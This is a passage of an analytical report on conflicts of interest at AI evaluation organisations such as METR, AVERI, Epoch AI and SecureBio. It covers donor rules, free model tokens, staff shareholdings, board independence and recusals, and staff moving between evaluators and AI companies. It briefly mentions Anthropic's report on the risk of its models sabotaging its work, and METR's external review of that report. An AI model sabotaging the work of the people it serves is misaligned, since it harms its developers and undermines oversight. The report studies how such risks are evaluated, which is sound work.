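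For now, the companies choose. METR's refusal to take payment from them is probably the best rule for an evaluator with enough donors, since it removes at least one of the two pressures. An evaluator without enough donors can reasonably charge for its costs, but it should publish the amount, because readers can learn little from a disclosed payment that could be $5,000 or $500,000.

### Donations from AI company employees

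METR used to be more relaxed about donations than it is now. In the same fundraising post, METR wrote that it was open to gifts from individual employees of AI companies, as long as the donors weren't senior decision-makers and the gifts made up less than half of its funding. It described this as an example of its "conflicting incentives".

It now refuses all such gifts.

The change happened between 2025 and mid-September 2026. A reply to the fundraising post dates METR's Audacious Project grant to "last year", and METR's *Updates* dates the grant's announcement to October 2024, so the exchange took place in 2025. By 15 September 2026, the Argentine news site El Destape had reported in *Revelan quiénes integran METR, la organización propuesta por Anthropic* that METR took no money from these employees. METR's list of updates includes a general funding update in August 2026 but no post whose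 title announces a new rule on gifts.

The old limits were weak because they would have allowed nearly $6.8 million from AI company staff in a year like 2024. They also relied on job titles, so they could miss a senior researcher who may have no formal authority over a release but owns many shares and cares deeply about how an evaluation turns out.

The new rule is simpler and easier to apply because METR only needs to know where a donor works. However, it does not cover a former employee who has kept their shares, or an employee's spouse unless the employee directed the gift. METR's list of supporters also does not give dates, so readers cannot tell which gifts arrived under the old rule.

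METR's About page does not explain the change. It may have been easier to make because METR has $71 million in new commitments and can afford to turn away donors. Refusing them still means losing donations from AI company employees, who are among the people who understand evaluations best and many of whom can afford to give.

AVERI, by contrast, accepts gifts from current and former non-executive AI company employees. Brundage told Fortune that these donors "know where the bodies are buried" and would love more accountability (Kahn, 2026, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute*). An employee who pays for outside scrutiny of their employer may well want it to be tough, but they may also own shares in the company, and a reader cannot tell which interest is stronger. AVERI's announcement does not name these donors or say how much they gave.

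AVERI has a better excuse than METR would, because AVERI is mainly a think tank and its donors usually have no particular safety finding to influence. The conflict would matter more in its pilot audits. It could also matter in its work on standards, where an AI company's staff might prefer audits that their employer can pass.

The absence of a majority donor is a weak safeguard. AVERI had raised $7.5 million when it launched, so one donor could have given $3.7 million without providing most of the money. One actual donor, the AI Underwriting Company, is an insurer that writes standards for AI. Brundage told Kahn that the company sees auditing as a way to check compliance with those standards. That gives it a commercial reason to want the audits AVERI promotes, even though it isn't the kind of company METR's ban covers.

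### Free tokens and office space

METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts benefits in kind. The largest is probably free tokens, the units of text by which companies bill the use of their models. METR acknowledged in an early post on its role as an auditor that companies were giving it computing credits for evaluation research. It now describes the free tokens as "significant" and uses them for evaluations, research and engineering.

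The benefits have grown since Anthropic gave METR internal access. Six METR employees now have Anthropic hardware, office space and access to internal systems, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Most of this is what the job requires, so it is not much more of a gift than the desk an auditor borrows to read a client's accounts.

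Tokens are harder to judge, because their value depends on what METR does with them. When METR uses free tokens to test the model of the company that supplied them, it gains little beyond the ability to run the test. Kahn reports that the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI expects developers of models that could pose systemic risks to give outside evaluators free access. But using free tokens to write its own software saves METR money it would otherwise have to spend, which makes that use close to a cash donation. METR has also acknowledged that several companies give it free access for research when it isn't evaluating anything for them.

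One can put a price on the tokens in several ways. Suppose an evaluator uses 50 billion free tokens in a year, and the public price is $10 per million:

- At the public price, the tokens are worth $500,000.
- If it costs the company $2 per million to run the model, the company has given up $100,000 in computing.
- If the evaluator would have bought only 15 billion tokens with its own money, it has saved $150,000.

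The company's cost is the least useful figure here, because a conflict of interest depends on what the evaluator stands to lose. In this example, that is between the $150,000 it would have to spend and $500,000, since the other 35 billion tokens are worth something to the evaluator but less than their full price. The upper figure would equal about 6% of METR's 2024 spending.

None of these methods works for an unreleased model. It has no public price and no substitute, so the evaluator could not use donors' money to buy access to it.

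METR's rules therefore require it to refuse $500 from an Anthropic engineer but allow it to accept tokens from Anthropic that are worth far more. The best defence of this odd result is that METR needs access to do its work and doesn't need the engineer's $500. That defence is convincing for evaluations but less so for engineering, where METR could buy tokens like any other customer and its donors could now easily afford the bill.

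METR could settle much of the doubt by publishing how many tokens it receives from each company and what they would cost at public prices, with a breakdown by use. Readers can't tell from the word "significant" whether the benefit is closer to 1% of METR's budget or 30%.

Having several suppliers reduces the pressure. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab have all offered AVERI credits. If one withdrew, AVERI could probably do its general research with another company's models.

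### A new recruit with shares

Suppose a researcher leaves an AI company for an evaluator and still owns $200,000 of vested (fully earned) shares. The AI company is private, so the researcher cannot sell them without its permission. Two months later, the evaluator agrees to test the company's new model, and the researcher is the best person for the job.

Apollo Research has the clearest rule. It recuses "any individual who is considered to have a financial interest" in the organisation being evaluated. It is unclear from the wording who makes that judgment. "Financial interest" is also undefined, so it is unclear whether a spouse's shares or a diversified pension fund would count.

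A less obvious gap is that Apollo's rule applies only to people with an interest in the organisation being evaluated. A researcher who owns shares in one company could therefore evaluate a rival's model, and a bad result for the rival might raise the value of those shares.

METR promises to mitigate conflicts where possible and to disclose in its reports any that remain. The researcher can't sell the shares, so recusal is the obvious form of mitigation. Whether recusal is "possible" depends on how METR weighs having a weaker team against removing the conflict. If METR kept the researcher on, its report would have to disclose the shares. Readers would then know about them, but not whether they had affected the choice of tests.

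SecureBio promises to disclose any potential conflict relevant to an assessment. A researcher's shares in the company being tested are clearly relevant, so the public report should mention them. The published principles would not require SecureBio to take the researcher off the work, and any stricter rule would have to come from its separate conflict policy.

The same researcher would face different rules in journalism or grantmaking. Transformer does not let its journalists own individual stocks in companies they cover or funds related to AI, though they may own broader index funds. An evaluator with this rule could not hire the researcher until they sold their shares, and it would lose many other experienced candidates too. Coefficient Giving prohibits its staff from trading in companies on a restricted list. Read literally, that rule would stop the researcher from selling their existing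 shares as well as from buying more, so the conflict would remain.

The strength of the incentive depends on the size of the holding. If a harsh report reduced the company's value by 1%, the researcher would lose $2,000, which would probably matter less to them than the damage to their reputation if they were caught softening it. An early employee with $10 million in shares would lose $100,000. A policy could reasonably treat these two people differently, but none of the public rules in the table sets an amount.

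Apollo's approach seems best in most cases. Recusing a researcher from one project burdens an evaluator much less than refusing to hire them, and it protects the finding better than a sentence of disclosure does. If a very small evaluator has nobody else who understands the subject, it could let the researcher answer colleagues' technical questions while someone else chooses the tests, scores them and writes the report. It should also disclose the arrangement.

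The researcher could get around a narrow rule by giving the shares to a sister, as Andy does in Bak-Coleman's example. The researcher would then own no shares but would still care about their price. A clause covering close relatives and recent transfers would prevent this fairly easily. Transformer, for example, discloses romantic and financial relationships but not friendships.

Recusing individuals cannot help when the evaluator itself owns the shares, as Epoch AI does. Its funding page does not name the AI and semiconductor stocks it holds, so readers cannot tell whether they include Alphabet, the parent company of Google DeepMind. Epoch AI evaluated Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician system in 2026. It could avoid this question and keep most of the hedge these stocks provide by excluding its clients from the portfolio.

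### What an outsider can check

Readers can check some of these promises against public evidence, such as the service income on METR's and FAR.AI's tax returns. METR and Epoch AI name many of their donors, so a journalist can look up where those people work. But Epoch AI only names donors who give $70,000 or more and may omit contracts worth less than $30,000, so an AI company could commission several small projects without being listed.

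A disclosure promise is easy to check if it requires a statement in every report. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), proposes that evaluators at minimum signal any potential conflicts when they report results. SecureBio goes further by promising to disclose funding "or the lack thereof" in every public report, so anyone who reads a report with no funding statement can see that SecureBio has broken its own rule.

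METR promises to disclose only the conflicts that it has not mitigated. If a METR report mentions no conflict, there may have been none, or METR may have mitigated or missed one. METR could remove the ambiguity by stating in each report that it asked everyone on the team about shares, family ties and job offers, and by describing what it did about the answers.

Outsiders can't verify compliance with most of the other rules. They can't see who owns shares, who stepped aside from a project or whether an employee directed someone else's gift. They usually can't see contracts either, so they can't confirm that an evaluator follows its ban on contingent payment. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) applied AEF-1 to real evaluation projects, but the contract terms were undisclosed, so it had to judge independence from signs in public documents.

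Some of this secrecy is deliberate. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes how METR sorts sensitive information, including information about its funding and its relationships with AI companies, into six levels, from public to strictly limited within METR. Companies won't trust METR with unreleased models unless it keeps secrets, but the same system can hide facts that would help readers judge its independence.

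A ban on payments is probably safer to trust than a rule on shares. A secret payment would involve people at two organisations and leave records at both, so it could come out in several ways, while a shareholding may be known only to the owner and perhaps a manager.

Staff are in the best position to notice a broken conflict rule, but they need a way to report it. FAR.AI's whistleblower policy lets employees go to a supervisor, the chief executive or a board member, and makes retaliation grounds for discipline. However, the policy is designed for illegal or dishonest conduct, and breaking a voluntary conflict rule isn't necessarily either. An employee who found that a colleague had failed to step aside might not be sure that the policy applied.

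Evaluators can also change their rules at any time. SecureBio has promised to keep a time-stamped changelog of its practices, which would let readers see when it tightened or relaxed one. A similar log at METR would have recorded the date METR stopped taking money from AI company employees.

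## Boards: who counts as independent and what directors can check

An evaluator's directors can check compliance with most of the conflict-of-interest rules that outsiders can't, because they can ask to see contracts, staff shareholdings and records of who stepped aside from a project. How closely they check probably depends on who they are, and in a field this small many directors also run, fund or work for evaluators.

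### What a board controls

A nonprofit's board has final authority but delegates most of the work. *Meet the Board*, from the research charity Wild Animal Initiative, lists two major responsibilities for directors: hiring and managing the executive director, and approving financial decisions. The directors also give feedback on strategy, which the executive director carries out. Boards usually also decide how to handle directors' and senior officers' conflicts of interest.

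The power to dismiss the chief executive is probably the board's most important power for protecting an evaluator's findings. The board could remove a chief executive who softened a report to keep a client. But staff opposition can weaken this power. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and reinstated him within days, after most of the staff threatened to leave.

Boards normally leave the wording of findings to staff. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit set up jointly by technology companies, civil society groups and universities, has an explicit rule about this. According to its *Transparency and Governance*, directors approve the overall research strategy but do not decide the substance or outcome of individual projects. Partnership on AI has good reason for the rule, because its bylaws reserve half the board seats for companies. *Our Team* lists directors from Microsoft, Amazon,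 Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI.

Nonprofit newsrooms divide the work in a similar way. Under a model policy from the Institute for Nonprofit News, the newsroom turns down donations that its board thinks would compromise its independence, and donors get no right to assign, review or edit stories.

This arrangement keeps a director with a conflict away from the text of a report, but a director without one may still have little idea whether the report is right. After the report is published, directors can partly make up for this by checking how the staff produced it. They could compare the draft that the AI company saw with the published version and ask who wanted each change. They could also check the contract for contingent payment and check whether anyone on the team is listed as owning shares. But they would struggle to tell whether a tester stopped too early, especially if they work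 for the evaluator only a few days a year.

The testers are more likely to know. Wild Animal Initiative encourages staff to talk to directors at any time, and has an email address that reaches the board without the executive director seeing the message. An evaluator could do the same at almost no cost, as long as it had directors who did not report to the chief executive.

### Directors and advisers

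Unlike directors, advisers cannot vote or dismiss anyone, and they see the accounts only if the organisation shows them. They also do not owe the legal duties that directors do.

Brundage distinguishes advisers from board members in announcing AVERI's launch. AVERI has five advisers, including the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and the policy writer Dean Ball, while Brundage describes the other two board members as the people who hold the team accountable. Epoch AI's *We’re a team of scientists investigating the future of AI* also lists five advisers, among them Brundage and Daniel Kokotajlo. As an adviser, Kokotajlo could only object or resign if Epoch AI published something Kokotajlo thought was misleading. Kokotajlo is also a director of Apollo Research, with one of three votes on its board.

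Readers can infer from a well-known adviser's involvement that someone respected was willing to be associated with the evaluator, but not that this person has checked anything.

### Who sits on the evaluators' boards

The table gives the directors whom the evaluators' own pages and other public sources identify.

| Evaluator | Directors | Main job or connection |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Adam Gleave | Chief executive of FAR.AI |
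| | Emma Abele | Former METR executive, on leave since February 2025 |
| | Others unclear | |
| SecureBio | Sources conflict | |
| Epoch AI | Jaime Sevilla | Epoch AI's executive director |
| | María de la Lama | Epoch AI's chief operating officer |
| | Ajeya Cotra | Technical staff at METR |
| | Tom Davidson | Researcher who has worked at Open Philanthropy |
| AVERI | Miles Brundage | AVERI's co-founder |
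| | Mike McCormick | Founder of Halcyon Futures, an AVERI donor |
| | Max Henderson | Not confirmed |
| Transluce | Not confirmed | |

METR's full board is hard to work out because public sources conflict. METR's *Emma Abele* lists Abele as "Advisor and Board Member", and Gleave's site, *Adam Gleave*, mentions a seat on METR's board. ProPublica's copy of the 2024 tax data gives only Gleave the title of director. The data service Impala lists Abele, Beth Barnes and Rajiv Dattani as board members, but not Gleave. METR paid all three as officers in 2024, so Impala may have confused officers with directors.

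SecureBio's board records are also unclear. Impala lists William Bradshaw, Benjamin Mueller and Vaishnav Sunil as board members, but it also lists Mueller and Sunil as each having been treasurer for part of a year. A treasurer is an officer and need not have a vote on the board. A Longterm Wiki summary of SecureBio's tax data instead names Liv Boeree, a former professional poker player, and Christine Parthemore, who has led a security think tank.

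Epoch AI's team page lists four people, apparently its directors, separately from its staff and advisers. Epoch AI's *María de la Lama* confirms that its chief operating officer is on the board.

None of these sources gives directors' start dates, so a reader of a 2024 report can't tell who was overseeing the evaluator at the time. Evaluators could easily fix this by publishing each director's start date, employer and other board seats.

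### Executives as directors

A paid chief executive who sits on the board fails nearly every test of independence, including the one on Form 990. Sevilla and de la Lama appear to make up half of Epoch AI's board, and Brundage is one of AVERI's three directors.

Executives know the work in detail, including which AI company is slow to grant access and which contract the budget depends on. Without this knowledge, directors might approve a plan that the staff can't carry out. But executives can usually share what they know by attending board meetings without a vote.

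An executive director should step aside when the board sets their pay, reviews their performance or investigates a complaint against them. At an evaluator, stepping aside matters most when there is a complaint, because it could be that the executive director changed a finding.

A second executive on the board makes this harder. A chief operating officer who votes on whether to dismiss the chief executive is judging the person who can normally dismiss them. The officer's pay may not be at stake, so an ordinary policy on financial interests might not require them to step aside.

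### Former executives

How soon a former executive counts as independent depends on the test. METR paid Abele $190,395 in 2024, so Abele could not have counted as independent on that year's Form 990. The form's test covers one tax year at a time, so Abele could pass it in the first full year without pay from METR or a related organisation. The New York Stock Exchange makes former employees of listed companies wait three years. If Abele's employment ended when the leave began, Abele could not pass that test until February 2028.

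Abele helped set METR up as a separate organisation and, according to METR's earlier profile, worked closely with Barnes on key decisions. A director with this background knows how METR produced its early reports and what AI companies asked for in return for access. That knowledge would be valuable if a new chief executive gave the board an overly favourable account of a negotiation.

The drawback is that a former executive may have to judge their own past decisions. If METR's board reviewed an access agreement that Abele had negotiated, Abele should answer questions about it and leave before the vote. The same applies to decisions about a close former colleague's pay or dismissal, though a policy limited to financial interests would not cover them.

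A former executive's new job may also matter more than the old one. METR's *Rajiv Dattani* describes Dattani as the chief operating officer in charge of METR's partnerships with AI companies, other evaluators and funders. Dattani later co-founded the AI Underwriting Company, an insurer and standards writer that is one of AVERI's donors. If Impala is right that Dattani is a METR director, Dattani should take no part in METR's decisions about doing business with the company or endorsing a standard that competes with the company's own. Under Form 990's test, the new job would count against Dattani's independence only if the two organisations had a deal that METR had to report.

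### Directors from other evaluators

METR does not pay Gleave, who therefore probably counts as independent on Form 990. Gleave runs a lab that tests AI systems and can ask METR's staff whether they tried hard enough to draw out a model's dangerous abilities. Few directors from outside the field could do that. Gleave also knows what access AI companies have offered FAR.AI, which could help METR bargain.

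Gleave should step aside from any contract between METR and FAR.AI, and from METR's plans to seek a grant or project that FAR.AI also wants. The right course is less obvious when METR negotiates with an AI company that pays FAR.AI. FAR.AI might lose that client if the company blamed Gleave for an unfavorable METR report. FAR.AI's fees were small in 2024, but its 10% limit on income from AI developers would have allowed about $2.4 million that year. METR's board should therefore ask for the current figure before each relevant vote.

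Cotra's position is similar. METR lists Cotra as a member of its technical staff, and in 2025 it paid Epoch AI to build a software engineering benchmark. If METR offered Epoch AI another contract, Cotra would be a director of the seller and an employee of the buyer, and should not take part in Epoch AI's decision. Epoch AI might also want to publish a study that contradicts METR's measurements. The board should not vote on whether to publish it, and this kind of conflict is a good reason to keep directors out of decisions about individual findings.

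The evaluators' boards and advisers also overlap. Gleave links METR to FAR.AI, Cotra links METR to Epoch AI, Brundage links Epoch AI to AVERI, and Kokotajlo links Epoch AI to Apollo Research. Even if these organisations tested the models separately, their directors could share assumptions and be reluctant to criticise one another, so agreement among the organisations may not amount to confirmation from several independent sources.

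### Funders as directors

Form 990's independence test doesn't count donations against a director, so McCormick can probably be an independent director of AVERI even though Halcyon Futures helps fund it. Partnership on AI classifies its main corporate funding as charitable contributions, so a director who works for Microsoft would normally count as independent too.

Funders see many organisations' budgets and plans, so they can tell when one is overspending or making unrealistic promises. They also have a reason to watch how the charity uses their money. Redwood Research's *Ajeya Cotra* describes an earlier example, in which Cotra was on the board of Redwood, an AI safety nonprofit, while leading grantmaking on technical research at Open Philanthropy, one of Redwood's funders.

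A funder's representative on the board should step aside when the evaluator decides whether to accept the funder's money and on what terms, and when it deals with an AI company in which the funder has invested. The representative has a matching conflict at the funder and should stay out of the funder's decision on whether to make the grant.

Recusal does little to limit a funder's influence, because the other directors still know who funds the organization. AVERI has no majority donor, but its announcement does not give Halcyon's share of its funding.

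This concern also applies, less strongly, to directors who used to work for a funder. Epoch AI lists about $47.8 million in grants since June 2022 from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. The two apparent directors who are not Epoch AI executives, Davidson and Cotra, have both worked there. Epoch's founding announcement names Davidson, then at Open Philanthropy, as an adviser. Cotra now works at METR and no longer decides on grants. Still, everyone on Epoch AI's board appears to have worked for Epoch AI or its largest funder.

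### How recusals can use up a board

A board can act only if a minimum number of directors, called a quorum, take part. The quorum is usually a majority of the seats, so a board of five needs three. Suppose an evaluator with five directors is considering a $600,000 contract to test an AI company's models.

| Director | Connection to the contract | Can vote? |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | Negotiated it | Yes |
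| Former executive | Owns $300,000 of the AI company's shares | No |
| Head of another evaluator | Bid for the same work | No |
| Funder's employee | The funder has invested in the AI company | No |
| Retired accountant | None | Yes |

Each recusal is sensible, but only two directors are left. If the bylaws don't count recused directors towards the quorum, the board can't approve the contract.

Some rules, such as Delaware's corporate law, let directors with an interest in a deal count towards the quorum while the others vote. Under such a rule, the evaluator could approve the contract with the votes of the chief executive and the accountant. If the accountant were ill, the chief executive would vote alone on a contract they had negotiated.

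The risk of losing a quorum also gives directors a reason to overlook one another's conflicts. If the remaining directors decide that the funder's investment is too remote to matter, the board has three voters and can go ahead.

Adding directors without ties is a better solution. If a quorum is a majority of seats and recused directors don't count toward it, a board of three or four can still vote with one director recused, a board of five with two, and a board of seven with three. Adding two outsiders to the board in the example would give it seven seats and four directors who could vote. Those four would be exactly a quorum, and only one of them would be an executive.

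Epoch AI's and AVERI's boards would have little room for recusals under this rule. If Cotra stepped aside from a contract with METR, Epoch AI's two executives would have two of the three remaining votes. If both executives stepped aside from a decision about Sevilla's pay, only Davidson and Cotra would be left, one short of a quorum. AVERI's board could still vote on a Halcyon grant without McCormick. But if the grant paid for a raise for Brundage, Brundage would also have to step aside, leaving only Henderson. The two organizations' bylaws may set different rules.

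### Do independent boards improve conduct?

There seem to be no studies of evaluators' boards, so the best evidence comes from companies and other charities. Beasley (1996), in *An Empirical Analysis of the Relation Between the Board of Director Composition and Financial Statement Fraud*, compared 75 US companies that had published fraudulent accounts with 75 similar companies that had not. Outsiders held about 65% of board seats at the companies without fraud and about 50% at the companies with fraud. Having an audit committee made no significant difference.

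This is probably the most relevant result for evaluators, because readers have to take financial accounts, like evaluation reports, largely on trust. But it doesn't prove that outside directors prevented fraud, because executives who wanted to cheat may have avoided appointing them.

*The Non-Correlation Between Board Independence and Long-Term Firm Performance* (Bhagat and Black, 2002) found that, among 934 large US companies, those with more independent boards performed no better in the long run. Unprofitable companies tended to add independent directors, so a simple comparison could make those directors look less effective than they are.

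Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas (2010) avoided this problem in *When Are Outside Directors Effective?* by studying US rules, introduced after the Enron scandal, that forced some companies to add outside directors whether or not they were in trouble. Performance improved at companies that outsiders could easily learn about, and got worse at those where information was hard to get. The researchers judged this difficulty partly by how many stock analysts followed a company and how closely their forecasts agreed.

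An evaluator seems hard for outsiders to learn about, because its work is technical, much of it is confidential and no analysts follow it. If the study's result applies to evaluators, replacing every expert on the board with outsiders could make oversight worse. It may well not apply, since the study measured financial performance and a good evaluator may have to publish findings that lose it money.

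Research on charities mostly looks at money too. In *Why Bad Things Happen to Good Organizations* (2017), Harris, Petrovits and Yetman used Form 990 data to study theft and other diversions of charities' assets. Charities with better governance were less likely to report a diversion, and audits and monitoring by lenders and government funders were among the features associated with lower risk. Better-governed charities are presumably also better at discovering theft, so the real benefit could be larger than the study suggests. Several of these features involve scrutiny from outside the board, so it is hard to say how much an independent board adds by itself.

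*The Effect of Nonprofit Governance on Donations* (2015), an earlier paper by the same three researchers, studied 10,846 charities and found that those reporting better governance generally received more in donations. An evaluator therefore has a financial reason to appoint a respectable board, even one that does very little.

### The case for expert insiders

Some organisations welcome directors with close ties to their field. The Hewlett Foundation's *Conflict of Interest Policy* (2020) says the foundation has always had directors, advisers and staff connected to charities it might fund, starting with its founders' ties to Stanford University, and has benefited from these connections. The foundation tries to minimise conflicts but considers such connections predictable among people who know the nonprofit sector well.

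The argument is at least as strong for AI evaluation, where far fewer people have the relevant knowledge. A board of retired judges and accountants could confirm that everyone had signed a disclosure form but miss a badly designed test. Its members would also have to rely on the chief executive to explain the technical work, which might leave them less independent in practice than a well-informed insider.

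Hewlett differs from an evaluator because it gives money away. A director's tie to a university mainly affects whether that university gets a grant, and the director can step aside from that decision. An evaluator mainly produces judgements about a handful of AI companies. A director with a tie to one of them has a conflict over much of the evaluator's work, and a director who steps aside from most of the important decisions isn't much use.

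Ties to other evaluators or to funders are easier to manage, because they affect fewer decisions. A sensible board might have one or two directors like Gleave and a majority with no current ties to AI companies, other evaluators or large donors. That majority could include people who have audited banks, investigated air accidents or reviewed drug trials. They might need help with the technical details, but they would know how organisations under pressure hide bad news. Directors can receive a modest fee and still count as independent under Form 990, and a fee might encourage them to read more of the documents.

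### A conflicts committee and a public record of recusals

A separate conflicts committee can review staff as well as directors. At Memorial Sloan Kettering, a New York cancer centre, a compliance office and a conflicts committee administer the policy, and a joint board committee oversees them, according to MSK's *Conflict of Interest and Commitment*. An evaluator with such a committee could ask it whether a researcher who owns shares in an AI company should work on a project. Otherwise the decision may fall to the project's manager, who needs the researcher to meet a deadline.

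The committee also needs to know about the evaluator's own dealings with a company. Under the Cystic Fibrosis Foundation's *Board and Officer Conflict of Interest Policy*, when a director discloses a commercial relationship with a company, the chair of the governance committee can require the foundation to list all its own business with that company. If an evaluator's director disclosed consulting work for OpenAI, such a list might include an access agreement, free tokens and an unfinished report. The director may not know about all of these, and the staff may not know about the consulting.

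Under the Hastings Center's *Conflicts of Interest Policy* (2026), the board's executive committee reviews disclosure forms, and a majority vote settles disagreements about whether a conflict exists. An evaluator's chief executive who sat on such a committee would be reviewing their own form. Digital Square's *Governing Board Conflict of Interest and Recusal Policy* requires a director who suspects a colleague of hiding a conflict to tell the chair and the organisation's director. This leaves no obvious place to report a conflict that the chair is hiding.

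A small evaluator could appoint a committee of three, with two members from outside both the organisation and the AI industry. State law generally allows only directors to exercise the board's powers, so the outsiders could recommend a decision but not make it, and they wouldn't solve the quorum problem. The board would still find it awkward to reject their advice, especially if it had promised to publish its reasons.

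Evaluators could also publish their recusals. An entry might read: "March 2027, contract with an AI company. Two directors recused themselves, one because of shares and one because of a competing bid. Three voted, including the chief executive." Readers could then see whether insiders had decided the matter, which neither a conflict policy nor a list of directors can show, and whether the board was using its policy. If METR dealt with FAR.AI several times and the record listed no recusal by Gleave, readers could ask why.

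The record could not reveal a conflict that a director had hidden from the board. It might also discourage some directors from declaring minor ties, although the entries could describe the type of tie without naming the person. The evaluator could hold back entries about confidential negotiations until it published its report on the company.

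## Staff who move between AI companies and evaluators

A record of recusals will often miss a researcher's next job. Someone who tests an AI company's model may join that company a year later. Readers could not have known this when the report came out, and the researcher may not have known it either.

### How a job can affect a judgement

Someone who joins an evaluator from an AI company may still feel loyal to that company and own shares in it. The evaluator can learn about the old job and the shares before the recruit starts, by reading a CV and asking a few questions, which gives it time to keep the recruit off certain projects. It can't measure loyalty, but it can assume there may be some.

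A recruit may also end up reviewing their own work. Someone who helped build a company's system for monitoring its AI agents is badly placed to judge how well that system works, however they feel about the company. This problem is easy to prevent because the recruit knows what they worked on.

A researcher's hope of a future job at an AI company is much harder to police because no document records it. A policy can only take effect once there is something to declare, such as an application, an interview or an offer, and by then the researcher may have finished the evaluation.

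People who join an evaluator from an AI company can still have friends there after they have sold their shares. Staff also leave evaluators for AI companies, and their friends at the evaluator could then end up reviewing their work, even if those friends have never worked at an AI company. An evaluator can ask its staff to name close friends and former managers at the company under review, much as Open Philanthropy did with its grant investigators. But it would have to rely on honest answers, and if it recused everyone who had a friend at Anthropic, it might have few reviewers left.

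Embedding evaluators in a company makes all this harder. Reuters reported that six METR employees have office space at Anthropic. They will get to know the people whose work they are judging, and Anthropic's managers will see how well they work, which is how many people get hired.

### Moves from AI companies to METR

METR's founder, Beth Barnes, did an early version of METR's work while at OpenAI. According to METR's *Beth Barnes*, she evaluated OpenAI's code models for misalignment before their release and also worked with DeepMind's chief scientist on forecasting progress in AI. She left OpenAI in the summer of 2022, partly because no neutral outside body was developing evaluations, according to TIME.

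Tom Cunningham, who works on METR's evaluation methods, was previously on OpenAI's Economic Research team, according to METR's page about him. A third-party career profile on The Org dates the move to October or November 2025.

Two safety researchers moved from AI companies to METR in 2026. Josh Engels left Google DeepMind in August, after turning down offers from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to The Indian Express' *‘We need more time’* (2026). Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team at the end of August and announced the move in September.

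Neither Engels nor Benton sounds like a loyal former employee. Engels wrote of a "terrifying chance" that AI systems will cause immense harm within five years. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, argued that competition pushes every leading company to spend too little on safety. If these views bias their work, they could make it too harsh. But Benton also wrote warmly of former colleagues, many of whom share the same fears, and a reviewer can distrust a company while trusting the people in it. Such a reviewer might be tough on the company's strategy but lenient about a friend's technical argument.

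Benton's case also shows how quickly the question of self-review can come up. METR published reviews of two parts of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report on 20 October and 5 November, both within about ten weeks of Benton leaving Anthropic. The report appeared in the month Benton left, so it probably drew on work by Benton's colleagues. The timing doesn't mean that Benton took part in either review, but METR still needed a rule on self-review by September.

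### Moves from evaluators to AI companies

Staff also move from evaluators to AI companies. In 2026 a researcher behind METR's best-known measurements, which track how long a task AI agents can complete, left after about 1.7 years to join OpenAI. The new job is to measure and model recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to develop better AI systems. The researcher publicly criticised OpenAI when joining, so the job doesn't look like a reward for treating the company favourably. But OpenAI's hiring process included seven interviews, so METR could have known about the possible move in advance if it had a rule requiring staff to report job talks.

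An earlier case seems to involve METR's former research lead. METR's job advert *Engineering lead*, written when the engineering team had three people, names Daniel Ziegler as research lead. In October 2025, Anthropic published a report on the risk that its models might sabotage its work. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) names Daniel M. Ziegler and Evan Hubinger as the internal reviewers. The two Zieglers appear to be the same person.

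METR wrote the external review of that report. If the names do match, one of the two internal reviewers was METR's former research lead. The other, Hubinger, was at some point Benton's manager at Anthropic. These ties make the internal and external reviews less independent of each other than a reader would assume from those labels, though they don't suggest that any reviewer was lenient.

Some staff leave evaluators to start companies rather than join AI companies. Rajiv Dattani ran METR's partnerships before co-founding the AI Underwriting Company. In April 2025 three Epoch AI researchers, Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, launched Mechanize, a start-up that builds environments for training AI agents. Its stated aim is to automate all work, and its natural customers are the AI companies that Epoch AI studies. A rule about joining an AI company would not cover staff who leave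 to start a supplier to AI companies.

### How many of METR's staff came from AI companies

METR lists 27 technical staff. At least three came directly from leading AI companies: Cunningham from OpenAI, Engels from Google DeepMind and Benton from Anthropic. Barnes, the chief executive, also used to work at a leading AI company. Infobae also reports that METR's staff include people from all three companies.

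The true number is probably higher. The staff list gives names and job titles but no past employers, so the count depends on individual profiles and announced moves, and would miss anyone who interned or contracted at an AI company and never mentioned it.

The list also changes often. A slightly earlier version had 25 technical staff and did not include Benton. People who leave are removed from the list, which makes departures harder to count than arrivals. METR's page *Michael Chen* is still online and lists Chen as former policy staff, but it doesn't name a new employer. These pages don't show what share of the people who leave METR go to AI companies.

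Even an exact count of former AI company employees would be a poor measure of influence, because one former OpenAI employee who runs the organisation has more influence than several who write software for it.

### Why evaluators hire this way

Evaluators hire people from AI companies mainly for their expertise. Much of what an evaluator needs to know about a company isn't public, including how it trains its models, what it logs and which safeguards its staff tend to switch off when rushed. Someone who has worked there knows which documents to ask for. Engels plans to study where misalignment comes from during training, which would be difficult for someone who had never seen a leading company train a model.

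Evaluators also have few researchers to choose from. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that Barnes told Business Insider a shortage of researchers limited METR more than a lack of money did. METR had 35 staff at the time and wanted to be many times larger.

METR competes with AI companies for staff, so it has to pay a lot. On its *Careers* page, it advertises base salaries competitive with those at top AI companies. Its *Member of Technical Staff, Research* listing offers $250,000 to $450,000, and its highest advertised salary had reached $503,000 by August 2026, according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese account of an interview.

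These salaries seem competitive. City AM's *US giant Anthropic poaches British AI firm founders in OpenAI rivalry* put the pay of Anthropic's London engineers at up to a reported £340,000, or very roughly $450,000. The remaining difference is shares, which a nonprofit cannot offer and which can be worth more than the salary at a fast-growing AI company.

High pay helps protect against conflicts of interest, though it looks odd at a charity. A researcher who could double their income by moving to an AI company has more reason to please such companies than a researcher who would get a similar salary plus some shares.

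Bank supervisors have long had a similar problem. *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) traced careers through a large sample of published CVs. It found that the time people spent in regulation grew shorter over the years, especially for the better educated. It also found that more regulators left for private jobs during booms, which is relevant to METR because AI has been in a boom throughout METR's existence.

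### What happened in older professions

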